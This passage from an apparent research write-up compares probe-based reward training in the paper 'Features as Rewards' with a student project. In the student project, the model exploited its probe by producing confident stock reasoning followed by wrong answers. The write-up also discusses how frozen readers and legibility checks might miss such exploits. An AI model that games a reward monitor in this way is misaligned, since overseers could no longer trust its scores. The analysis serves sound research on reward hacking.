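One pair of probes finds factual claims in the text and estimates whether they are false. When a claim looks false, the model writes a short passage in which it keeps, retracts or corrects the claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and their scores are part of the reward. Prasad and colleagues trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. They estimate that computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with about $344,000 for using Gemini throughout.

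The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims, 13 from its corrections of individual claims, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the text while the model was still writing, which made it more careful in what followed. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the model without this training produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations, so the 58% figure overstates what training on the probes' scores contributed.

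Still, the student project showed no sign of the collapse. The trained model made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it had not simply become vague. Results on standard benchmarks hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on one test of general knowledge. The probes also worked about as well on the trained model's hidden states as on the original model's. However, Gemini both supplied the training labels and judged the results, although the team checked samples by hand.

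Several differences in design could explain why one experiment failed and the other worked:

| | Student project | *Features as Rewards* |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states behind the reward | A copy of the model, updated throughout training | The original model, frozen |
| Text that the probe reads | The reasoning, before the final answer | The whole correction or retraction |
| Other parts of the reward | None | Scores for legibility and staying on topic |
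| Generator | 0.5 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |

Prasad and colleagues emphasise the frozen reader, which prevents the model from raising its reward by changing its hidden states without changing its text. But the exploit in the student project was visible in the text, and a frozen reader might have scored the same stock phrases highly. A legibility check would probably have passed them too.

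The probe's input may matter more. In the student project, the probe read the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, which cannot depend on later text. The final equation therefore had no effect on the reward, and the model could get the full reward for confident reasoning followed by a wrong answer. For selection, this was a minor weakness because good reasoning usually led to a correct answer in the original model, but training broke that link. The probes in *Features as Rewards* instead read the correction itself and were trained on graded examples of the behaviour the model was meant to learn.

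The tasks also differ in how easily the model could earn the reward through the intended behaviour. A 12-billion-parameter model can often withdraw a doubtful claim or recall the right fact, but for a very small model, imitating careful reasoning may be easier than getting better at arithmetic. Prasad and colleagues similarly argue that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe in their setting, but accept that further training might change this. Neither study varied these design choices one at a time. Repeating the CountDown experiment with a frozen reader, and then with a probe that reads the final equation, would show which choices matter.
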